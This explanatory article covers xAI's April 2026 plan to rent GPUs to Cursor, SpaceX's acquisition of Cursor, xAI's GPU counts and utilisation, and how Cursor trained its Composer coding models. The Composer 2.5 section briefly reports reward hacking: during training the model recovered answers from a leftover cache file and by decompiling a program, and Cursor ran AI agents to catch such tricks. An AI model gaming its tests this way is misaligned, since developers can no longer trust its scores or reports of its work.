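# xAI's plan to rent GPUs to Cursor, April 2026

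## The report of April 2026 and the companies involved

In mid-April 2026, Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, planned to let Cursor use tens of thousands of its GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI models. Cursor makes a program for writing software with AI, and it wanted the GPUs to train Composer 2.5, the next version of its coding model. Within a week, SpaceX, the rocket company that had bought xAI in February, announced an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX completed the purchase in August.

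Grace Kay wrote the Business Insider story and attributed it to unnamed sources. The Ben's Bites newsletter item *xAI plans to let Cursor train Composer 2.5 AI coding model* reproduces her headline and summary. According to Kay's sources, xAI planned to give Cursor access to some of its compute (chips and the networking, storage and power around them), amounting to tens of thousands of GPUs, for Composer 2.5. Kay interpreted the plan as a new strategy in which xAI would act like a cloud provider, a company that sells the use of its computers, and earn revenue from chips it already had.

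That inference was sensible, but the story did not include enough facts to test it. Kay did not report the price, the length of the arrangement or the exact number of GPUs, and neither company confirmed the plan. The word "plans" also left it unclear whether anyone had signed an agreement.

Doolpa's *xAI to Supply Tens of Thousands of GPUs to Cursor* (2026) says the story appeared on 15 April, while other accounts say 16 April. The claims became more definite as other outlets repeated the story. Doolpa described a purely commercial rental with no ownership stake, which turned out to be wrong within days. The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B* stated that xAI "began renting" to Cursor that week, although Kay had reported only that it intended to.

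The Information, a subscription news site that covers technology companies, also covered the story. Doolpa lists one of its briefings, on xAI renting computing power to Cursor, among its sources. In May, Martin Peers of The Information treated the Cursor arrangement as settled, a deal struck a couple of weeks before xAI agreed to supply a much larger customer, the AI developer Anthropic. Kay later moved to The Information and wrote in *Cursor Is Developing an AI Agent to Compete With Claude Cowork* that Cursor had started leasing compute from SpaceX's AI unit in April. Her article is weak corroboration because she also broke the original story.

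The two companies provided better confirmation that the core of Kay's report was right. Cursor announced on 21 April that it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and would train on Colossus, xAI's data-centre complex in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the prospectus for its share sale, describes a compute agreement from April under which SpaceX provides Cursor with "certain GPU cluster compute capacity". But Cursor's announcement does not give the number of GPUs or mention Composer 2.5, and in April those details came only from Kay's sources.

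### xAI, SpaceX and Cursor

Musk founded xAI in 2023. It develops the Grok AI models and chatbot and owns the social network X. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), dated 31 January 2026, set out the terms on which SpaceX took over xAI's holding company. The Information reported that the purchase took place in early February, for $250 billion in SpaceX stock. Musk has since called the business SpaceXAI. Because xAI was part of SpaceX by April, it was SpaceX that contracted with Cursor, even though the GPUs were xAI's.

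SpaceX was then preparing its initial public offering. The Next Web reported that it planned to list on the Nasdaq in June, raising up to $75 billion at a target valuation of $1.75 trillion. Commentators disagreed about what the Cursor deal meant for investors. Peers argued in The Information that it complicated Musk's pitch, because if xAI had to look outside for a competitive coding product, it was unclear what SpaceX's shareholders had got for their $250 billion. The Next Web argued that an option to buy a fast-growing software company would make the offering more attractive, even if SpaceX never used it.

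The share sale is also why outsiders know as much as they do about the contracts. A company that offers shares to the American public has to file a prospectus describing its business, risks and important agreements. SpaceX filed its first public version on 20 May, a month after the deal, and its shares began trading on 12 June, according to Fortune (2026). Anyone writing in April had only anonymous sources and two brief announcements to work from.

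Cursor is a code editor in which a programmer describes a change in ordinary language and an AI model writes or edits the code. Its maker, Anysphere, Inc., is also commonly called Cursor and began in 2022, according to Daily Sabah's *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B* (2026). Users can pick a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, or use Composer, which the company trains itself. *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), an analyst note from the financial data firm PitchBook, reported more than a million daily users and a revenue run rate of $2 billion, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

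Cursor's valuation rose from $2.5 billion in January 2025 to $9 billion that May and $29.3 billion in November, according to Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site that cites TechCrunch for the figures. By April 2026 Cursor was negotiating at a valuation above $50 billion.

### GPUs and the business of renting them

Engineers first designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Neural networks involve similar arithmetic. A modern AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and nearly all the computation in using it is multiplying and adding large tables of them. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs in AI data centres. Its H100, released in 2022, is still a common benchmark for comparing other chips.

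Developers use GPUs for two jobs that put different demands on a data centre. In training, software feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired result, calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error, and makes the changes. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In a large run, thousands of GPUs share the work and must exchange results after every step, so they normally sit close together on a very fast network. One faulty chip can hold up the others. A run may last weeks or months.

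Running a finished model, called inference, does not change its weights. Each request needs one or a few GPUs and does not depend on other requests. The load rises and falls with the number of users and lasts as long as the product has any. The Information noted that developers can run finished models more predictably, and so waste less of each chip's capacity, than they do in research and training.

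Business Insider's story was about training. A company in Cursor's position wants a large block of connected GPUs for the length of a training run. Buying them would tie up a lot of money in chips that lose value as newer ones appear, and the company would also need a building and power for them. Renting avoids both problems, provided someone has a block available.

Such rentals are usually priced by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. The "tens of thousands" of GPUs in the April report could mean 20,000 or 90,000. Renting 20,000 for 30 days comes to 14.4 million GPU-hours, while renting 90,000 for 180 days comes to about 389 million, 27 times as many. The hourly price is also missing. Readers could learn from Kay's story that xAI had found a customer, but not whether the income would be trivial or substantial.

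A company that rents out GPUs buys the chips, installs them in a data centre, and supplies the electricity, cooling, networking and repairs. Customers pay by the hour, or reserve a block for months or years, usually at a lower hourly price. They bring their own data and software and normally keep any models they train. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out GPUs as part of much broader cloud businesses, and CoreWeave specialises in it. The rental company has already paid for the chips and the building, so its costs stay mostly the same whether a GPU is busy or idle, and its profit depends heavily on how many hours it sells.

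Developers of leading AI models normally rent computing power from others. Peers wrote in May that renting out their own capacity was "unheard of for most of them", because they need all the computing power they can get and keep looking for more. Doolpa quoted two reactions on X from April. One commentator saw xAI "turning into CoreWeave", and another thought xAI was dropping out of the race to build the best models.

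### The sequence of events in March and April 2026

- March: xAI hired two senior leaders from Cursor, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, both of whom would report to Musk. Erin Woo and Theo Wayt of The Information had this from one person with direct knowledge of the move.
- 19 March: Cursor released Composer 2, the predecessor of the model in Kay's story.
- 15 or 16 April: Business Insider published Kay's report.
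- 17 April: TechCrunch reported that Cursor was in talks to raise more than $2 billion at a valuation of $50 billion.
- 19 April, a Sunday: SpaceX and Cursor signed the option agreement, by the date in SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing about the eventual merger. CNBC reported on the fundraising talks the same day, as SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) recounts.
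- 21 April, a Tuesday: the companies announced their partnership and the option. Cursor dropped the funding round.

xAI's two hires from Cursor were an earlier attempt to fix the problem that the April deal also addressed, its weakness in coding. At a conference in the week of the hires, Musk said xAI was "currently behind on coding" and predicted that it would overtake its competitors by the middle of the year. Most of xAI's co-founders had already left. Hiring two people was a cheap way to acquire some of Cursor's knowledge. The hires suggest that xAI did not yet expect to buy the whole company, though it may have.

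A person familiar with the matter told TechCrunch that, until a few hours before SpaceX's announcement, Cursor was on track to close its funding round later that week. AI News' *How SpaceX preempted a $2B fundraise with a $60B buyout offer* (2026) reposts that article, which describes Cursor as negotiating with SpaceX and the investors in parallel. The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap* reports that the venture capital firms Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and that Cursor halted it as part of the deal. Investors apparently still expected on the Tuesday to put in $2 billion, although, according to the later filing, Cursor had given SpaceX an exclusive right to buy it on the Sunday.

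SpaceX and Cursor were probably already discussing a purchase when Kay's report appeared, three or four days before the signing. SpaceX's filing shows that Cursor's board had to consent by the time of signing, and that Cursor supplied a disclosure schedule, a list of facts that qualify its promises to the buyer, with the same date as the option. The package also included a standard form of agreement for securing shareholders' support. Lawyers seldom prepare all that for a $60 billion company in a few days. TechCrunch, as relayed by Machine Herald, reported that SpaceX had offered Cursor compute in the weeks before the announcement.

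The most likely explanation is that Kay's sources knew about the computing half of a larger deal that was nearly finished. SpaceX's prospectus describes the two halves together as "a compute and option agreement". Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a press release from Cursor's lawyers, also pairs the April option with a partnership on model training. The Next Web instead interpreted the rental as a sign that the commercial relationship was older than the announcement. Cursor may have used some of xAI's GPUs under a looser arrangement before 19 April, but the filings describe no earlier contract.

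Some people guessed at the larger deal straight away. Doolpa reported that the technology writer Ed Zitron and others saw the rental as a possible first step towards an acquisition. Doolpa dismissed the idea because a company raising money at a $50 billion valuation did not seem about to sell itself.

Under the agreement announced on 21 April, SpaceX could buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or else pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work. The prospectus later split the $10 billion into two fees. PitchBook's analysts noted that SpaceX's 72-word statement did not address whether the agreement was binding or whether rival bidders could still come forward. They also had to guess what the joint work would be, and correctly guessed that it meant training a coding model on xAI's machines.

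SpaceX announced on 16 June, four days after its shares began trading, that it was using its option to buy Cursor. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* describes the staff meeting that Musk joined by video on the day the purchase closed in August. Cursor had been an outside customer for about four months by then, and any rent it pays now moves from one part of SpaceX to another.

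## Why xAI had GPUs to rent out

Tens of thousands of GPUs were a small part of what xAI had in April 2026. The most credible count from that spring is about 500,000, so 20,000 GPUs for Cursor would have been 4% of the total, and 90,000 would have been 18%. But published counts ranged from 100,000 to 550,000, and SpaceX advertised the equivalent of a million.

### How many GPUs xAI had

Much of the disagreement comes from writers counting different buildings. SpaceX's prospectus calls xAI's first data centre, on Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis, "Colossus" and the later ones in Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi, "Colossus II". Journalists often call the first site "Colossus 1" and use "Colossus" for all the sites.

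*xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, has the best description of the original Colossus. In September 2025 it listed roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and about 30,000 GB200s, for a total of about 230,000 GPUs. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The GB200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell. *SpaceX*, by the financial newsletter robonomics, splits the Hopper GPUs into 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. The site used around 300 megawatts of power.

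Several of the lower figures are versions of this one. GMT8 Press' *Transitioning computing power services provider to generate revenue*, a report from the week of the Cursor story, gives about 200,000 GPUs for all of xAI. The technology blogger Martin Alderson gives about 220,000 for the original site. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) wrote on the day of SpaceX's announcement that Colossus housed 100,000 H100s, its size when it opened in 2024.

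The number of GPUs at Colossus II is harder to determine because the site was still growing. xAI bought the first warehouse on 7 March 2025. By 22 August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues could count 119 chillers outside it, enough to cool about 110,000 GB200s. That was an estimate of the building's capacity, and they warned that GPUs start running some time after a building is ready. Together with the GPUs at the original site, 110,000 more would make 340,000.

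By spring 2026, The Information put xAI's total at around 500,000 GPUs. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives the highest count, but it wrongly describes all of them as H100s and H200s. xAI had been installing Blackwell GPUs since 2025. A reasonable estimate for April is 500,000, give or take perhaps 100,000.

### What "a million H100s" means

SpaceX said in April that its GPU capacity matched the processing power of 1 million H100s, SiliconANGLE reported. An H100-equivalent count is calculated by dividing each GPU's speed by that of an H100 and adding up the results.

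A GPU's speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. SiliconANGLE's figure of 35 trillion operations per second for the H100 is for 64-bit numbers, which scientists use in simulations. AI developers train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. The H200 has the same rating, so its weight is 1. Each Blackwell GPU in a GB200 system has a rating of about 2,500 trillion, so its weight is about 2.5.

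For the original Colossus, the sum is 200,000 × 1 + 30,000 × 2.5 = 275,000 H100-equivalents. The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of GPUs, assuming that xAI had 200,000 Hopper GPUs and the rest were Blackwell. The last column shows the weight each Blackwell GPU would need for the sum to reach a million H100-equivalents.

| Total GPUs | Blackwell GPUs | H100-equivalents at a weight of 2.5 | Weight needed for 1 million |
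|---|---|---|---|
| 230,000 | 30,000 | 275,000 | 26.7 |
| 340,000 | 140,000 | 550,000 | 5.7 |
| 500,000 | 300,000 | 950,000 | 2.7 |
| 550,000 | 350,000 | 1,075,000 | 2.3 |

SpaceX's figure of a million and The Information's figure of half a million are therefore consistent, but neither proves the other, because SpaceX didn't explain how it calculated its figure. Blackwell GPUs can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 has no hardware for. Comparing Blackwell at 4 bits with the H100 at 8 bits would count each Blackwell GPU as five or more H100s, so about 360,000 GPUs would be enough to claim a million.

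### The 11% figure

Reports that xAI was using only 11% of its GPUs misinterpreted a real figure, but many readers took them as the explanation for why xAI had GPUs to spare.

On 8 April, a week before Kay's story, Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* quoted an internal memo by Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who had just become xAI's president. Nicolls called the training performance of xAI's compute "embarrassingly low" and said the company planned to improve it significantly within two months. Business Insider's article does not give a percentage, but by mid-April GMT8 Press had reported that xAI had internally disclosed a utilisation rate of about 11% in training, against 35% to 45% for the industry. The Information later attributed the same number to a person who had seen the data in an internal memo, and credited Business Insider with reporting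 on the memo first. The figure therefore comes from an xAI memo, very probably Nicolls's, which outsiders know only through journalists.

The Information also identified the measure as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the number of useful operations a GPU performs per second divided by its theoretical peak.

Meta's Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, makes a good example. Ceramic, an AI infrastructure company, sets out the numbers in a blog post. Meta trained the model on about 16,000 GPUs and fed it 16 million tokens (short pieces of text) at each step, so each GPU handled about 1,024 tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, two to compute the model's output and four to work out the corrections. Each GPU therefore had to do 6 × 405 billion × 1,024, or about 2,490 trillion, useful operations per step. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion per second, that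 would take 2.5 seconds. Meta reported an MFU of about 40%, which means that a step really took about 6.3 seconds:

2,490 trillion ÷ 6.3 seconds ≈ 395 trillion per second, and 395 ÷ 989 ≈ 40%.

With an MFU of 11%, the same step on the same GPU would take about 23 seconds. Nobody else could use the GPU during that time, even though its arithmetic units would spend most of it waiting for data from memory or results from other GPUs. Training Llama on all 15 trillion tokens would take nearly eight months instead of about two, and would occupy all 16,000 GPUs throughout.

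The share of GPUs assigned to a job is separate from MFU, and could have been 95% while MFU was 11%. Wccftech confused the two when it multiplied 550,000 by 11% and concluded that xAI was using the equivalent of about 60,000 GPUs, a mistake pointed out by a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News. If the other 490,000 had been idle, that would largely explain why xAI had GPUs to rent out. The Information also blurred the two measures slightly by blaming low utilisation partly on quiet spells between experiments. If xAI included those spells in its average MFU, some of the shortfall was idle time, but the reporting doesn't show how much.

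The 11% figure may also look worse than it was. Ceramic notes that an MFU of 40% is typical, but it falls to about 20% for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token) trained with 8-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the theoretical peak without doubling the useful work. If xAI calculated its MFU that way, 20% is the fairer comparison. Another Hacker News commenter thought heavy use of reinforcement learning could explain the figure. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a lot of text and learns from how well it scores, and generating text one token at a time leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. Still, a researcher at a rival company told The Information that 11% was appallingly low, and Nicolls evidently agreed.

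At 11% MFU, xAI's 500,000 GPUs did about as much useful work as 137,500 would at 40%. MFU that low would normally make a company short of GPUs, but it also made each GPU worth less to xAI than to a competent tenant, who would pay by the hour and could get several times as much work out of it. It also left xAI room to free GPUs by improving its software. Doubling MFU to 22% would have let xAI do the same work with 250,000 fewer GPUs, far more than Cursor wanted.

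### Weak demand for Grok

Martin Peers of The Information preferred the simplest explanation, that xAI didn't need all its capacity because Grok was not getting much traction. Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to models from many companies through a single account, supports this explanation. According to Tunguz, usage of xAI's models there grew to nearly 6 trillion tokens a week between August and November 2025, level with Anthropic and OpenAI. By April 2026 it had fallen 90%, to 0.6 trillion. Tunguz attributed the drop to competition from Chinese and American AI developers.

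OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the fall is good evidence that developers who compared Grok with its rivals stopped choosing it. But OpenRouter's numbers do not include people who use Grok through its own app or on X, or businesses that buy from xAI directly. In a later post on SpaceX's prospectus, Tunguz reported 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features. SpaceX counts anyone who used the service even once in 30 days, so this figure does not measure how much people use Grok.

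The lost traffic would also have freed few GPUs. A drop of 5.4 trillion tokens a week is about 9 million tokens per second. If each GPU handles 1,000 tokens per second, the drop would free about 9,000 GPUs, which is less than 2% of xAI's total and smaller than Cursor's block. That rate is a cautious assumption, because most of the tokens in coding work are input, which GPUs process quickly. The OpenRouter figures are more useful as a sign that Grok was not growing into the capacity xAI had built for it.

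xAI's own researchers probably needed less as well. Business Insider reported that the company had shed dozens of employees since February, including parts of the teams behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, and Macrohard, its project to build AI agents that operate computers. Fewer researchers run fewer experiments, and experiments use a large share of the GPUs at any AI developer. Nobody has published figures for how much xAI's internal use fell.

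### Technical trouble at Colossus

In June, after SpaceX had leased all of the original Colossus to Anthropic, Ludlow (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* that engineering problems had led to the decision. His unnamed sources said the company had planned to train its most advanced models on three data-centre campuses at once. The original Colossus is more than ten miles from the other two, and the connections were too slow. Ageing network equipment made the delays worse.

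Light takes about 80 microseconds to travel ten miles through optical fibre, while machines in the same building can reach each other in a few microseconds. Machines often exchange data many times within a training step, so the delays add up. Training across several sites is still possible, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues singled out Google as the best at it, so distance was not xAI's only obstacle.

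Ludlow's sources also blamed the mixture of GPUs. The original Colossus had Hopper, Blackwell and some older processors, while the newer sites were more uniformly Blackwell. As a rough illustration, suppose xAI had 230,000 GPUs at the original site and 270,000 Blackwell GPUs at Colossus II. If each Blackwell is worth 2.5 H100s, Colossus II alone would be worth 675,000 H100s. If the two sites were connected and every GPU got an equal share of each training step, the Blackwell GPUs would sit idle until the Hoppers finished. All 500,000 GPUs would then run at the speed of an H100, so adding the old site would make training slower. Engineers can reduce the loss by giving slower GPUs smaller shares, but that complicates the software, and xAI's software was already performing badly.

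A tenant could avoid most of these problems. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic would use the site for inference, which doesn't need fast links between sites and can run on a mix of GPU types. Cursor wanted to train a model, but tens of thousands of GPUs would fit inside one building, so it wouldn't need the slow connections between sites.

Ludlow described the capacity at Colossus 1 as "not being fully utilized internally". Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, summarised Ludlow's story for The Next Web and added that SpaceX rented out the site "not because it had surplus capacity" but because it could not make it work for its own models. Ludlow's article does not support that contrast, since a data centre that its owner cannot use well is, in practice, surplus.

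The technical explanation also doesn't cover everything SpaceX leased. A prospectus passage posted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) on his blog shows that Anthropic's contracts covered Colossus II as well, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic's head of compute had confirmed the expansion. Wccftech reported that the AI developer Reflection also leased GB300s, which are newer than the GB200, at Colossus II. Those GPUs weren't on old networks or mixed with mismatched GPUs. Ludlow's account explains well why SpaceX gave up the original Colossus entirely, but not why it had more to spare elsewhere. The account is also about Anthropic's lease in May, so applying it to Cursor's in April is an inference.

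### Building ahead of need

xAI built at remarkable speed. It put up the original Colossus in 122 days, and by the SemiAnalysis estimate it got Colossus II to 200 megawatts of cooling in six months, where Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had taken 15 months for a similar amount. Its supplier of gas turbines expected to have more than 1.1 gigawatts running for it by the second quarter of 2027. GMT8 Press reported a plan for a million GPUs, and a belief on Musk's part that xAI's future advantage would come from having more computing power than its rivals.

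xAI built at that pace ahead of demand. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that xAI had yet to earn any meaningful revenue from outside Musk's companies while Colossus II was being built. Alderson suspected that xAI had planned too much capacity and that use of Grok was far below its projections. Developers also tend to build enough capacity for their largest training run, but they don't always need all of it. The Information described bursts of heavy use followed by quieter periods while researchers study the results.

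The timing fits this explanation best. SpaceX's prospectus, as Willison quotes it, stated in May that Grok 5 was training at Colossus II while outside customers used "select compute capacity". xAI had moved its main training work to the newer site before finding another use for the older one, which had a mix of GPUs. Demand for Grok was too weak for inference to use up the spare capacity.

Musk implied that xAI had compute to spare when he said of Anthropic's lease that, if compute became very tight, "we might need it back at some point" (quoted in Ludlow). *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that SpaceX had agreed by July to provide roughly 325,000 GPUs to Anthropic and another 110,000 to Google. Together that is about 87% of the half million xAI had in the spring. xAI was still adding GPUs, so the remaining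 13% is not necessarily all it kept for itself, but a company short of compute for its own models would hardly have leased out so much.

### Revenue before the share sale

SpaceX had another reason to find tenants quickly: it was about to ask investors to pay for a company that included xAI and its large losses. GMT8 Press wrote in April that income from renting out compute could ease some of their concerns, and Quiroz-Gutierrez linked the rental business to pressure from analysts to justify SpaceX's valuation. Alderson thought the later leases involved some financial engineering, and noted that Google, one of the tenants, was also a major shareholder in SpaceX.

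The Cursor deal could only have helped the share sale by showing investors that a well-known AI company had signed a contract for SpaceX's GPUs. The prospectus gave results for the first quarter, which ended on 31 March, nearly three weeks before SpaceX signed with Cursor, so those results could not include any of Cursor's rent. The share sale may well explain why SpaceX signed in April instead of waiting, but it doesn't explain why SpaceX had GPUs to spare. If SpaceX had needed every GPU for Grok, renting some out for publicity would have seriously harmed Grok.

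Renting also continued long after the shares began trading. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November it brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and that Musk was warning his engineers they could be fired for wasting GPUs. xAI had little use for the GPUs it was renting out in April, but by November its own researchers had to justify using GPUs that a rival would pay for.

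## What Cursor needed the GPUs for

Cursor wanted GPUs so that it could rely less on other companies' models. It was losing money reselling them, and two of its main suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had started selling their own coding tools. Cursor could run its own model, Composer, more cheaply. But improving Composer took more computing power than Cursor could get, and in April it said it was "bottlenecked by compute".

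### Reselling competitors' models

When a programmer picks a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, that company charges Cursor for every token the model reads or writes. But Cursor's individual customers paid a flat $20 a month, so the heaviest users could cost Cursor far more than they paid.

Cursor tried to pass on these costs in June 2025. According to Simplify, a jobs site that summarises news about employers, Cursor replaced its request limits with a $20 allowance for usage, charged at the suppliers' prices. That paid for about 225 requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model, or about 9 cents each. Some customers used up their allowance after a few prompts, and Cursor's chief executive apologised and offered refunds.

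Cursor couldn't raise prices much because its suppliers were also competing for its customers. Anthropic launched Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, in February 2025. According to Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, Claude Code overtook Cursor's revenue late that year and reached an annual rate of $2.5 billion by February 2026. OpenAI's Codex had reached $1 billion in January. Asplund writes that Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority.

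Anthropic could also afford to be generous with its own subscribers. The Decoder, citing Forbes, reported that a subscriber paying $200 a month for Claude Code could use up to $5,000 of compute. If that figure is based on Anthropic's list prices, serving the subscriber cost Anthropic less than $5,000. As a customer, Cursor had to pay Anthropic's profit margin as well as the cost of running the model.

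The best figure for Cursor's losses is a gross margin of minus 23% for the quarter that ended in January 2026, reported by The Information. This means Cursor spent about $1.23 on the direct costs of providing its service for every dollar of revenue. At the $2 billion annual revenue rate it reached in February, that margin would mean a loss of $460 million a year before paying for research or most salaries. The true margin may have been worse, because The Information used Cursor as an example of a startup that counts some of its spending on running models as marketing rather than as a direct cost.

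Cursor's margins improved in the spring. Sacra, the research firm that published Asplund's article, estimated that Cursor was making a slight gross profit by April, thanks to Composer and to sending more requests to cheaper models. devtake, relaying TechCrunch, reported that sales to large companies had become profitable while individual developers still lost Cursor money. Asplund's later article gives a margin of about minus 20%, which conflicts with Sacra's estimate and may be an older number. Either way, Composer was already helping Cursor's finances before Cursor had any of xAI's GPUs.

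OpenAI also stood to lose a lot of revenue from a break with Cursor. According to Simplify's summary of a September WIRED article, Cursor was one of OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of 2026, and OpenAI expected more than $1 billion a year from it. OpenAI still decided to cut Cursor off after SpaceX bought it, because it did not trust Musk's company to follow OpenAI's terms of service.

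### How Cursor trained the first Composer models

Developers normally start building a language model with pretraining, in which they train it on trillions of tokens of text and code to predict each token from those before it. The compute needed grows with both the number of weights and the number of tokens, so doubling both takes four times as much. Cursor initially avoided most of this work by building on open models, which other developers had pretrained and released. The Decoder reported that Cursor's Composer team had only about 20 researchers.

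AgentScout's *Cursor Business Model Deep Dive* dates the first Composer to October 2025. That Composer was a mixture-of-experts model that Cursor trained for coding with reinforcement learning. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning works in a later version. The model attempts the same programming task several times. Software scores each attempt on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely.

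Suppose the model attempts a task eight times, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and three attempts pass. The average score is 0.375. Each pass is 0.625 above the average, so training makes the choices in that attempt more likely. Each failure is 0.375 below it, so training makes those choices less likely. If all eight attempts pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. A better model therefore needs harder tasks, which usually take longer.

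Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute because the model generates its own training data. A single attempt at a coding task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Eight attempts of 200,000 tokens each would total 1.6 million tokens, and Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same task twice. Each attempt also needs its own virtual computer with a copy of the code, so the model can edit files and run tests.

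For Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning more than 20-fold. The model's score rose from 38.0% to 44.2% on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, and by eight or nine percentage points on two public benchmarks. The gains were useful, but at that rate further progress would soon require very large numbers of GPUs.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor changed its approach for Composer 2, which it released in March 2026. It started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and continued pretraining it before using reinforcement learning. Kimi has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

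Continued pretraining uses the same prediction task as ordinary pretraining, but with data chosen for a particular purpose. Cursor used mostly code. It used most of the compute on passages of 32,000 tokens, then used passages of 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle large projects, and finally trained it briefly on worked examples of coding tasks.

To test whether this stage was worthwhile, Cursor gave a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder, three different amounts of continued pretraining and then put each version through identical reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards. In the Composer 2 run, prediction error fell in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training, so each doubling of training lowered the error by the same amount. Cursor therefore had evidence that more compute would help, but that each further gain would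 require more compute than the last.

Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that a developer spotted the model's name in a response from Cursor's servers. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission. Moonshot confirmed in a statement, reposted by Willison (2026), that Cursor had permission to use the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

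Cursor did more to build Composer 2 than The Decoder suggested when it called the model a tweaked version of Kimi. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that Kimi accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used to make the finished model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 36.0% for Kimi. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work through a computer's command line, it scored 61.7%, compared with 47.3% for Kimi.

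The improvement was much smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug reports from public software projects. Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi. Kimi scored only 65.1% when Cursor ran it through its own software, so part of Composer 2's advantage may come from learning to use Cursor's tools. That still helps people who use Cursor. CursorBench also resembles their work more closely than the public tests do, because its tasks come from Cursor engineers' own sessions. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench.

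### Composer 2.5

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it uses the same Kimi model as its predecessor but was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. To make one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program that has a good set of tests. Composer then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests show whether it succeeded. This gives Cursor a large supply of difficult problems that software can mark.

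Composer sometimes found ways to cheat. In one case it used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another it decompiled a program to recover code it was supposed to reconstruct. Cursor used AI agents to look for such tricks, which added to the compute needed for training.

Cursor also changed how it corrected small mistakes. If Composer makes one bad tool call among hundreds, the mistake hardly affects the final score. Where the mistake occurred, Cursor's trainer inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates what the model would probably have done with it. It then trains the model to behave that way without the hint.

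Cursor's *Composer* page compares the result with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| Benchmark | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7% | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| CursorBench 3.1, best setting | 52.2% | 63.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |

Composer 2's score on CursorBench is lower here than in its own report because version 3.1 has harder tasks. Composer 2.5 roughly matched Opus 4.7 but was well behind GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on the Coding Agent Index, an independent ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis, the settings of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that ranked above it cost about 10 to 60 times as much.

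That price difference matters more to Cursor's business than a few points on a benchmark. Cursor charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for the standard version of Composer 2.5. A job with a million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would cost a customer about 63 cents. Cursor does not disclose what Composer 2.5 costs to run, but it doesn't have to pay a competitor for the model.

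### What tens of thousands of GPUs could do

The compute available for a training run is the number of GPUs multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. For 30,000 H100s running for 30 days at 35% utilisation, that gives:

30,000 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.35 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

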